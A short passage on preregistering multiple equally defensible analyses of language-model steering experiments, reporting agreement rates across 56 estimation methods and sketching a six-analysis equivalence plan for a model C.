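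When several analyses are equally defensible, registering just one would be arbitrary, so the team can register them all, along with a rule for combining the results. Pinto compared 56 ways of estimating each shift. For every model and type of steering that met the study's validity rule, at least 93% of them agreed on the direction. In one excluded case, where the outputs had degraded at high steering strengths, only 25% did. Strong agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on the choice of analysis, but it can't rule out an unlucky sample, because all 56 analyses use the same data.

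For model C, the team could register three judges and two ways of handling unreadable answers, which makes six analyses. It would claim equivalence only if all six intervals lie between −5 and +5, so it would need no correction for multiple tests.
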